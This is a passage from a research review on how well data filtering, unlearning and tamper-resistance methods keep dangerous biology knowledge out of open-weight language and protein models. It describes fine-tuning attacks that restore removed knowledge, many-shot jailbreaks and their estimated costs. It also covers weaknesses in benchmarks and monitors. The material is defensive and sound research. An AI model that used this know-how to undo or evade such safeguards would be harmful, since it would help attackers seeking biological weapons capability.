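The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One dropped the guessable questions, leaving 868. The other presented the model with one answer at a time, and the answer it rated as the most likely continuation of the question counted as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table shows the results and scores on MMLU's general exam questions.

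| Training data | Without guessable questions | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the answers were rated separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the models could compare the choices, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, perhaps because some multiple-choice tricks still worked after the guessable questions were removed. The weak filter's slightly lower score on this version is within the margin of error, which is about 3 points either way for a test of 868 questions. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge.

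Even the unfiltered model had limited dangerous knowledge. To save money for more experiments, the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. On the version without guessable questions, it scored 43.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 64.6%.

### How much is 10,000 steps?

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set, the same kind of papers that the filter had removed. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens:

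16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens per step

32,768 × 10,000 ≈ 328 million tokens

The reported total is a little lower, at 305 million tokens, so either the step count is rounded up or some passages were shorter. As a share of everything the model had read in training, that is

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

The filtered models resisted this attack better than any post-training safeguard in the comparison, and the researchers estimated the margin at more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, a test that RMU had failed, also left their biology scores unchanged, while a model protected by circuit breaking soon regained its knowledge. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, rather than containing it in a hidden form that harmless text could restore.

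In absolute terms, 0.06% is very little. Four attack runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs). In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run costs about $50 and conclude that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance* reports only that the models resisted up to that point, so full recovery may cost more. Still, an attacker who can pay for 10,000 steps can probably pay for 50,000.

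Data could be a bigger obstacle. The attack used 24,453 fairly harmless papers that WMDP's developers had already collected as stand-ins for dangerous material. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect, but nobody has worked out how much of it an attacker would need.

### A model can use what it reads

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but a user can still supply them in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Someone who connected a filtered model to a search engine could presumably get similar results.

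The researchers reply that such a person could use the search engine without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a fact stated in one abstract. It is less reassuring when the model explains a paper to a novice or combines information from several papers, because a multiple-choice test of this kind doesn't measure that help.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, and the combination gave the broadest protection when the researchers tried one kind of attack at a time. But when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract, none of the defenses they tested worked.

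A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by offering everyone a filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. With an open-weight model, any user can supply such a database.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the forget set to include errors, then mixed the result into the annealing data. This slowed relearning a little on one test, but on the others it didn't help and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text full of biological vocabulary helped the models guess, even though the facts were wrong.

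### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of a few sentences wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead used a classifier to label each token. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. The goal was for the models to learn biology but not medicine from a public collection of educational web pages.

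In the simpler version of the method, the training loss skips the flagged tokens:

L = − Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier flagged that token and 1 if it didn't. The medical words stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which removes the medical words from the context too.

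Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with different filter settings and found that token filtering harmed biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the flagged tokens made predictions of medical text so much worse that an unfiltered model could match them with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

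Another approach keeps the suspect documents and trains against them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at unwanted material. Such a step, called gradient ascent, is the usual training step with the sign reversed:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the stand-in. An attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to bring their 1-billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level at predicting medical papers as when the model had only been filtered. That is a large improvement if it survives attacks by other people. An early form of TAR, which also trained a model to make errors, misled researchers because it only made the attacker's first few steps fail. Glarou and Jaggi have published their code, so others can check whether something similar happens here.

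### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. According to *Deep Ignorance*, two teams, including Maini and colleagues, found in 2025 that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on it. Both teams suspected that a model needs some understanding of harmful behavior to avoid it.

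*Deep Ignorance* ran its own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers.

They explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. Knowledge here means precise facts that a model can learn only from a small part of its training data, such as how a particular virus responds to a particular mutation. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as insulting the user or trying to comply with any request. Filtering should block knowledge much better than propensities, because a model can put together an insult from words found in almost any text but can't work out a laboratory result it has never read about.

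This fits the results so far, including Rathi and Radford's finding that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Filtering would have made refusal training harder if a model had to know a subject to refuse questions about it.

The distinction is still a hypothesis, and the direct test of it used a single pair of small models. It also doesn't separate real misuse into two distinct categories, because a model that helps someone make a weapon needs both the facts and a tendency to share them, and filtering can remove only the facts.

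### A genome model without a twin

Developers of specialized biology models filter their data too. Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this exclusion held up in the 7-billion-parameter version. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations on a virus, and how deadly a strain is.

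For sequences, the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on close relatives they had held back. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one GPU, the model predicted a held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. Fine-tuning helped less with more distant relatives. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next level of classification up, 1,000 steps improved predictions somewhat in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other.

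The researchers measured how well the model's rankings of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Evo 2's correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. The researchers got almost the same result, 0.159, without changing the weights, by training a linear probe on the model's activations for several thousand measured mutations. A similar probe, trained on 37 strains of influenza to predict deadliness, reached a correlation of 0.46 with results in mice.

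Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering may leave useful information inside the model. They also say the correlations are modest and don't show that the model is a real-world threat. The deadliness result covers only one kind of virus, and the 0.46 correlation came from the best-performing of many layers.

A bigger problem is that nobody has trained an Evo 2 with the missing viruses, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back. The researchers used ESM-2, an unfiltered protein model, as a stand-in. Evo 2 came close to it after fine-tuning, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins. Wei and colleagues also ran the same probes on an ordinary Llama model, which did clearly worse. That suggests Evo 2 has learned something relevant, but it doesn't show whether this is knowledge of viruses or general knowledge of genomes that also applies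 to viruses.

### Protein models with twins

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, dealt with this problem by training both versions themselves. They built models with ESM-2's design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each size once on all the proteins in a public database and once without the viral ones. For some sizes they also tried narrower filters, such as removing only proteins from viruses that infect people.

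Filtering worked as intended before any attack. In the largest model, it lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins and left it about the same for other proteins. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered model had performed best.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. At every size, the models matched their unfiltered counterparts at predicting viral proteins, and fine-tuning even the largest cost less than $80 in computing. When the researchers then trained a fine-tuned model and its unfiltered counterpart to predict laboratory measurements, their scores on new viral proteins ended up within 0.001 of each other.

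These results look much worse for filtering than those of *Deep Ignorance*, but the attacks differed in length. The protein models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 315 billion they had trained on. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* stopped at 0.06% of its models' training tokens, and a longer one might have made those language models recover too. The attackers of the protein models also had ideal data, since the missing sequences are in public databases and need no expert to write them up.

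Maiwald and colleagues found that, at 650 million parameters, removing some virus families from the training data mostly affected the model's performance on those families. The model needed examples from a family to do well on it, so restricting access to a small amount of sensitive data might make an attacker's work harder even when the model itself is public. But they trained each version only once, and their tests measure general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

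### Data, code and computing power

None of these filtering experiments on language or protein models started with a frontier system's weights, and the largest model trained for them had 6.9 billion parameters. Open-weight models did help with the preparation. *Deep Ignorance* used Llama 3.3 70B to draw up its keyword list and built its classifier from ModernBERT. A closed model could probably have drawn up the list, since Claude wrote the test questions, and ModernBERT is very small by current standards.

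The researchers needed public training data and working code so they could start from a known training process and change one part of it. They also needed a lot of computing power. A single training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, and the contract for all the runs cost $476,000. A company donated GPUs for building the filters. The tampering tests ran on Isambard, a publicly funded British computing cluster, and Maiwald and colleagues also used its AI system.

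Publishing the finished models is also useful because it lets other people attack them. *Deep Ignorance* released its filtered and unfiltered models, along with many intermediate checkpoints. The researchers judged this safe because the models are weaker than open models of the same size that anyone can already download. They held back only the collection of removed documents. Maiwald and colleagues were more cautious and released no weights, filtered data or fine-tuning code. Anyone who wants to check their results can follow the published method but has to pay to repeat the training.

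This research could therefore continue much as before if developers stopped releasing frontier weights, and releasing more of them would help little unless the data and training code came too. Even then, few outsiders could afford the training runs. The compute needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text as those in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 158,000 GPU-hours, and a comparison needs at least two such runs. As of 2025, the companies that can afford this at frontier scale had said little about what they filter or how well it works.

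## Does safeguard research need models that hold dangerous knowledge?

Most of the safeguard research described so far used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Researchers removed proxy biology, medicine or made-up birthdays from their models, then checked whether the knowledge came back. This creates a dilemma for anyone who defends open weights on research grounds. If stand-ins are good enough, developers can withhold dangerous models without hindering research much. If they aren't, researchers need the models whose release people fear.

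### Why a harmless subject can stand in

The main methods don't depend on the subject being dangerous. RMU uses the same formula whether the text to be forgotten is about viruses or sports. A filter removes whatever the researcher has trained its classifier to flag.

Deeb and Roger's retraining attack worked about equally well on WMDP questions, the years of major 20th-century events, and ordinary exam subjects. Testing only the history dates would have led to the same conclusion about these methods as testing only WMDP.

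Invented facts give researchers more control. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 fictional authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on this material, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the models could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. The researchers could therefore train a second model without the chosen authors and see exactly how a model behaves when it has never learned about them. To do the same for a real fact, they would have to repeat pretraining.

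They compared the two models with a ratio:

R = average P(wrong answer | question) / P(reworded correct answer | question)

Each probability is adjusted for answer length. R is low when a model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to false ones, even if it no longer repeats the wording it learned. After successful unlearning, the values of R should look like those of the model that was never trained on the authors. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried came close. They designed their benchmark with privacy in mind, but *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

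The third option is to use a real but unrelated subject, such as the medicine that Rathi and Radford filtered out. They could publish their models' mistakes in full, including a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Researchers who tested a model on dangerous virology would have to keep many of its answers private, so readers would have to trust their grading.

### When stand-ins give different answers

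Tests on invented facts can be misleading, as Deeb and Roger found with made-up birthdays. For two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy on the birthdays, even though both methods had failed on knowledge from pretraining. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge only superficially, which makes it easier to remove. They tried only one invented dataset, but models also learn about the made-up authors through fine-tuning, so tests on them may also make a method look more effective than it is.

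Document filtering outperformed the safeguards it was compared with in tests on both medicine and proxy biology, but by different margins. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much training text to restore medical ability after document filtering as after RMU. *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents, found that filtering outperformed other safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The two studies used different models, safeguards and definitions of recovery, so the difference in subject may not explain the gap. Even so, a number measured on medicine should not be applied to virology.

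When researchers test a method for erasing knowledge on a harmless stand-in, a failure is usually more informative than a success. If the method can't erase harmless virology, there is little reason to expect it to erase dangerous virology. But a method that erases invented birthdays may still fail to erase anything a model learned in pretraining.

### What WMDP-Bio measures

Proxy biology is the closest of these stand-ins to the real thing, but a model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by picking the longest answer. Shown only the answer choices, the three open models in the *Deep Ignorance* test scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, the expected number would have been

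1,273 × 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 ≈ 180

The models evidently used many of the same clues. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's publication, which is evidence against the explanation that the models had seen the benchmark in training.

Some of this apparent guessing probably requires knowledge of biology. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain influenza enzyme does. Only one of the four choices is a true statement about influenza, so anyone who knows the subject can pick it without reading the question. The results in *Deep Ignorance* also suggest this. The unfiltered model got 73% of the questions right when it saw them in full, while the two main filtered models got 49% and 57%. If tricks such as answer length were the whole explanation, removing biology papers from the training data should have made much less difference.

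The researchers dropped all 405 questions from one of their stricter versions, which therefore probably discards some real measurements of knowledge along with the tricks. In the other version, the model rates each answer separately, so they had to leave out 197 questions that make sense only when all the choices are visible, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

They also checked whether the filtered models were simply bad at multiple-choice tests. After extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, the unfiltered model and one filtered model each improved by about two points on the version of the test without guessable questions. The filtered model was still about ten points behind, so lack of practice doesn't explain its lower score.

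These changes make WMDP-Bio a better test of whether a model knows certain facts. They don't help much in comparing strong models, which already answer most of its questions correctly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b on the original version, with margins of error of about two points. Both models have open weights, so anyone studying how to remove proxy knowledge from a fairly strong model can already download one and doesn't need another release for that purpose.

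### Facts and skills

An attacker would also need to plan, notice problems and fix them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that WMDP's chemistry questions don't show whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. The biology questions have the same format and limitation.

In the laboratory runs by Liu and colleagues, the model's first attempts at robot code often contained errors, such as the wrong name for a piece of equipment. Once a person passed back the error message, the model consistently fixed the problem in one try. It did better in the laboratory than in the simulator, perhaps because it didn't always check its own work unprompted. A recall test would have counted the wrong name as a failure and not measured the model's ability to correct it.

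This objection applies more to multiple-choice questions than to stand-ins in general, since the runs used standard test DNA and measured a skill with ordinary uses. Researchers can measure a good deal of planning and troubleshooting on harmless tasks. It is less clear how far success on a well-documented procedure carries over to unpublished work. In the same benchmark, the agents did worst on the task with no published protocol.

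Unlearning a skill is harder to test than unlearning a fact. Deeb and Roger's test works only on knowledge that divides into unrelated pieces, such as people's birthdays. They point out that coding doesn't divide this way, and troubleshooting an experiment probably doesn't either.

### Can general biology supply the missing knowledge?

A dangerous ability may also depend on material that no one would label dangerous. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text containing medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English web pages.

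The best biological evidence comes from Wei and colleagues' tests of Evo 2. Its developers had left human viruses out of the training data, but the model's activations still helped predict the effects of mutations in those viruses. Fine-tuning on some viruses also improved its predictions for close relatives, so an attacker might need data from only a few representative species, and a list of forbidden species would be a poor guide to what a developer should remove.

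This result weakens the assumption that removing a list of proxy facts will remove the ability they represent. It doesn't show that dangerous ability is everywhere in biology, because the improvement mostly faded with more distant relatives, and predicting DNA sequences is very different from advising a person in words.

### What a stand-in can settle

Stand-ins work best for questions about a method, such as whether RMU erases knowledge or hides it, but badly for questions about a particular model, such as how much it would help an attacker after RMU. The table applies this distinction to each line of research.

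| Research | A stand-in can show | It can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Whether a jailbreak or fine-tuning stops the refusals | Whether the answers would then be of use to an attacker |
| Unlearning | Whether a method leaves knowledge in the weights | Whether the text chosen for forgetting covers what an attacker needs |
| Tamper resistance | How much training on a given dataset restores the knowledge | How hard it would be to collect the dangerous data |
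| Data filtering | Whether a model trained without a subject stays ignorant of it | Which documents a developer should remove |
| Red-teaming | Whether a model can do harmless tasks that need similar skills | How much uplift the model provides for an attack |

The case for using a dangerous model is clearest when measuring uplift, because tests on a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't show how much a more knowledgeable one would help someone. Human trials can use a harmless task, as the 2026 study of novices did, but someone then has to judge how similar that task is to building a weapon. That judgment needs experts who know the dangerous work and, ideally, a comparison with a model that has that knowledge.

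### Where does useful biology end?

A developer who wants to remove dangerous biology has to decide what counts as dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that it avoided this decision by treating performance on WMDP-Bio as the target. A random sample from its keyword list includes "inactivated vaccines", "memory B cells", "bioinformatics" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. The strong filter removed any document with two terms from the list, so it could easily have removed an article on how vaccines produce immune memory.

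Stand-ins can measure this kind of collateral damage. *RippleBench* (2025) starts from 584 topics in WMDP-Bio, such as anthrax and smallpox, and finds 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each. From these it generates about 353,000 questions at increasing distance from the original topics. Testing a model on them before and after unlearning shows how far the loss spreads. The correct answer is C 44% of the time, which is a familiar flaw, but it matters less when comparing two versions of one model because both are tested on the same questions.

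But an article's distance from the anthrax article on Wikipedia doesn't measure how dangerous its contents are. An article on an anthrax vaccine and one on an old weapons program might be equally close, and a developer would presumably want to treat them differently.

The medical experiments suggest that filtering makes such fine distinctions harder. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, but they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would have more trouble training it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in ordinary biology, which the researchers were trying to preserve.

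To draw the line well, specialists would have to work out which knowledge each dangerous task depends on, and test whether a model fails at the task without it. Such a test requires a model that can do the task to begin with. Even with those results, how much vaccine research to give up for a given reduction in risk would still be a policy decision.

### Who should hold the dangerous models?

Even if a study needs a dangerous model, the weights don't have to be public, because a small number of people can do the measuring. The developer is an obvious candidate, since it already has the model and can make a version that doesn't refuse, but it has a commercial interest in finding that the model is safe. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute has no model to sell and can employ people with the necessary clearance, so it should be able to run the tests itself rather than just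 read the company's report. Vetted outside specialists could join where neither has the right expertise.

Outside researchers can sometimes give a company a test to run instead of getting access to its model. SecureBio's researchers wrote the tasks in *ABC-Bench* and supplied the scoring. According to Liu and colleagues, major AI companies have used the tasks on their own models, which let them keep their weights private.

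Keeping safeguard methods secret, by contrast, would make the research worse. Outsiders attacked a public model and discovered that RMU hides knowledge. A company testing RMU in private might have believed the original results for much longer. It would be sensible to develop and attack safeguards in public using proxy knowledge, then have a few trusted testers use dangerous knowledge to check the safeguards that withstood attack. The WMDP Benchmark reports a small version of this using private test questions, though only in multiple-choice form and on one small model.

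Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, it is too late to choose who has it. Testers should still be careful about what they publish, since a detailed account of which questions the model answers well could save an attacker some work.

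## Do findings from small open models carry over to frontier systems?

Besides working on harmless topics, researchers have mostly studied small models, usually with no more than 8 billion parameters. Frontier systems are far larger, so these results help protect them only if size doesn't change the results too much.

### How large is the gap?

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs about

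C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each model in *Deep Ignorance*, this comes to

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

*Compute-intensive models* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 900 times as many as a training run in *Deep Ignorance*. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, from early 2025, is about 20,000 times as many. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and more than 30 models have since reached that scale. Lee (2025) reports that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month, which is equivalent to roughly 18,000 runs the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Better training methods let newer models do more with the same compute, so these ratios don't directly measure ability.

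The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than small ones. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* cited a lag of six to twelve months behind closed models. Hossain and colleagues put it at "several months" in February 2026, and Epoch AI estimated about four months in May 2026. These estimates may rest on different measures, so they don't show how fast the gap is closing, but all three put it at a year or less.

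A researcher who needs a nearly state-of-the-art model can download one, but retraining it is much harder. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight takes about eight times as much memory, or 560 such GPUs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning needs much less, but few academic groups could afford to repeat dozens of attacks with different settings and seeds on a model this size.

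### Weaknesses carry over best

Attacks that researchers developed on open models have repeatedly worked on closed ones, and erasing the refusal direction worked on open models of very different sizes. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, so someone who finds a weakness in a small model can test for it in a larger one by trying the same attack.

How serious the weakness will be is harder to predict. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected published results on how safety problems change with model size, and they point in different directions:

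- **Poisoned training data:** larger models were more susceptible, in a comparison of models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.
- **Jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers:** larger models needed fewer examples.
- **Red-teaming by people:** models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters.
- **Jailbreaks in general:** one comparison found no link with size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

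Canale found no reported relationship between model size and vulnerability to harmful fine-tuning, the weakness that matters most once weights are public. A result from a 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a good reason to test a larger model for the same weakness, but it doesn't reliably predict how severe the weakness will be.

### Defenses often need retuning

A defense has to withstand every attack someone might try, and it can stop working when the model changes. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that its unlearning method kept its advantage over other methods in three model families. One was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which, like many of the largest models, uses only part of its network for each token. This is useful evidence that the method works on different designs, but the other two models had 8 and 9 billion parameters, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the advantage would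 hold in much larger models.

TAR did badly when other researchers moved it to a smaller model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a related defense called PATCHER. Both defenses simulate an attacker's fine-tuning, but TAR simulates a new attack for every update to the model, which gets very expensive if the attack is long. PATCHER runs one long attack, records how far it moved the weights, and reuses that displacement, δ, for many updates:

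L = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is low when the model gives safe answers, and α sets the balance between safety before and after the simulated attack. In one test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers fine-tuned the protected models on harmful examples. Harmful requests then succeeded 18.2% of the time with PATCHER, 56.0% with ordinary safety fine-tuning and 91.2% with TAR. In *TamperBench*, TAR had helped a little on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

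PATCHER's results also depended on the attack. With a different set of harmful examples, its figure rose to 71.4%, close to the 76.1% for ordinary safety fine-tuning. The researchers also tested it on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and report that it works across sizes. However, the largest model they tested is only about five times the size of the smallest.

The best settings for a defense can also change with model size. Glarou and Jaggi alternated pretraining on filtered text with steps that make a model worse at medicine, and compared starting those steps at the beginning of training with starting them 60% of the way through. In a model with 224 million parameters, the early start gave only 60% as much resistance as the late one. At 521 million, it gave about 85% as much and did less damage to biology. Someone who chose the late start based on the smaller model might keep it for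 a larger one, where the early start may be better.

Studies of unlearning give mixed evidence on whether findings carry over to larger models. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that larger models had memorized more before unlearning. A model ten times larger scored about 1.9 times as high on reproducing text word for word and about 1.3 times as high on answering reworded questions. After unlearning, models of different sizes had forgotten to a similar degree, and the larger ones had kept more of their other abilities.

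That is encouraging, but those scores measure forgetting rather than resistance to relearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how much knowledge came back after unlearning. Larger models recovered less knowledge about Harry Potter with both methods it tested, but more knowledge about real politicians with one of them. Dangerous biology is real-world knowledge from pretraining, so the politicians are probably the closer comparison.

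### Measured numbers carry over worst

Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much fine-tuning it took to undo four safeguards at four model sizes. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacked model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering plus suppression steps |
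|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

A power law, T = a·Nᵏ, can summarize each column, where T is the number of tokens the attacker needs, N is model size, a is a constant, and k describes how fast T grows with N. Calculated from only the smallest and largest models, k is about −0.1 for document filtering and 0.8 for filtering plus suppression. An attacker needed slightly less text to undo filtering in the largest model than in the smallest, but over five times as much to undo filtering plus suppression.

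The larger models were also trained on more text. Each model used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training text grew ninefold from the first row to the last. The attack on document filtering fell from about 0.006% of that text to 0.0005%, and even the attack on suppression fell from 0.017% to 0.010%.

Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, but an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training compute to close it. RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did. In the largest model, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing the stronger form of token filtering.

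None of this predicts how many tokens or steps a safeguard will last in another experiment. Document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, about 3,000 times as many, though the *Deep Ignorance* model was less than seven times larger. The two experiments also covered different subjects and tested recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which probably depends partly on style, and a model can pick up style quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions.

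The choice of test mattered even within Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. They continued the attack on their two largest models until it had used 0.08% as much text as the original training. By then, the models with suppression did no worse on medical questions than those with token filtering. They also changed some settings for the largest model and trained each version only once, so their exponents are rough estimates.

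A small error in an exponent produces a large error in a long extrapolation. Going from 1 billion parameters to 1 trillion turns 2.09 million tokens into about 400 million with an exponent of 0.76, but into 66 million with an exponent of 0.5.

Canale describes a further problem, which concerns the effort a defender needs to reach a fixed level of safety. If that effort is the sum of several power laws, the slowest-growing one can dominate in small models and hide the others. Suppose it is

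effort = 100·N^0.5 + N^1.2

with N in billions of parameters. Around 1 billion, the total grows with an exponent of about 0.51. Extending that trend to a trillion parameters predicts less than half of the true effort, because by then the second term is the larger one. Whether real safeguards behave like this is unknown, but a good fit on small models wouldn't rule it out.

### What changes in a frontier system

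Frontier systems differ from small open models in more than size. The *Deep Ignorance* models answered one question at a time and had no training as chatbots or agents. A frontier model can reason at length, search for papers and check its own work. Even the small filtered models could use a scientific abstract in the prompt, and a stronger model should be able to do more with it. A test of what a model remembers will then be a less reliable measure of what it can help someone do.

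Stronger models may also learn more from whatever a filter misses. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list caught 98% of proxy documents in a test. If it missed the same 2% in a collection 30 times larger, 30 times as many of these documents would get through, and a stronger model would need fewer of them to learn from. The model might also work out some of the filtered material from ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefits of filtering could therefore grow with model size at first and then shrink. Their models were too small to show whether this happens.

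Labeling the data could also get harder. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 and a 9-billion-parameter model from Google to help label text for much weaker models. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger one to do the labeling. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. It might take a frontier model to recognize which harmless-looking passages teach a dangerous skill, though probably not to recognize a virology paper.

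A jailbreak that succeeds on a small open model may fail on a frontier system because a classifier outside the model blocks it. Rathi and Radford also point out that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason about a dangerous task at length, which gives a monitoring system more text to inspect. This helps only while a company runs the model on its own servers.

### The experiment that would settle more of this

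How tamper resistance changes with model size was still largely unmeasured in mid-2026, and it remains so for large models. Rathi and Radford's curves stop at 1.8 billion parameters, and Glarou and Jaggi's stop at about 1 billion. Maiwald and colleagues went up to 3 billion, but with protein models. *Deep Ignorance* tested a single model size and listed scaling trends as future work.

A proper measurement would go roughly like this:

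1. Choose at least five sizes, for example 1, 3, 7, 20 and 70 billion parameters, with the same design and the same number of training tokens per parameter.
2. At each size, train one model on all the data and one on filtered data. Apply unlearning and tamper-resistance methods to copies of the unfiltered model.
3. Attack every protected model with the same harmful-knowledge stand-in. Search for the best learning rate separately at each size, and repeat the attack with several seeds.
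4. Record how many tokens the cheapest successful attack needed to match the unfiltered model, both in predicting text and in answering questions. If no attack succeeds, report the number as a minimum.
5. Fit the curve to the four smaller sizes, publish a prediction for the largest, and only then attack it.

The exponent k would then have a practical meaning. Fine-tuning also takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the attacker's computing bill grows as

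6 × N × T ∝ N^(k+1)

If k is zero, attacking a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute, because each token takes ten times as much. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the compute for the original training grows faster, as N², so the attack takes a shrinking fraction of it unless k is at least 1. None of the safeguards that Glarou and Jaggi tested had a k as high as 1 over their full range of sizes.

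The filtering half of this experiment would cost about $1.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 26 times the compute of one *Deep Ignorance* model, or roughly 400,000 GPU-hours, and the experiment needs both a filtered and an unfiltered version.

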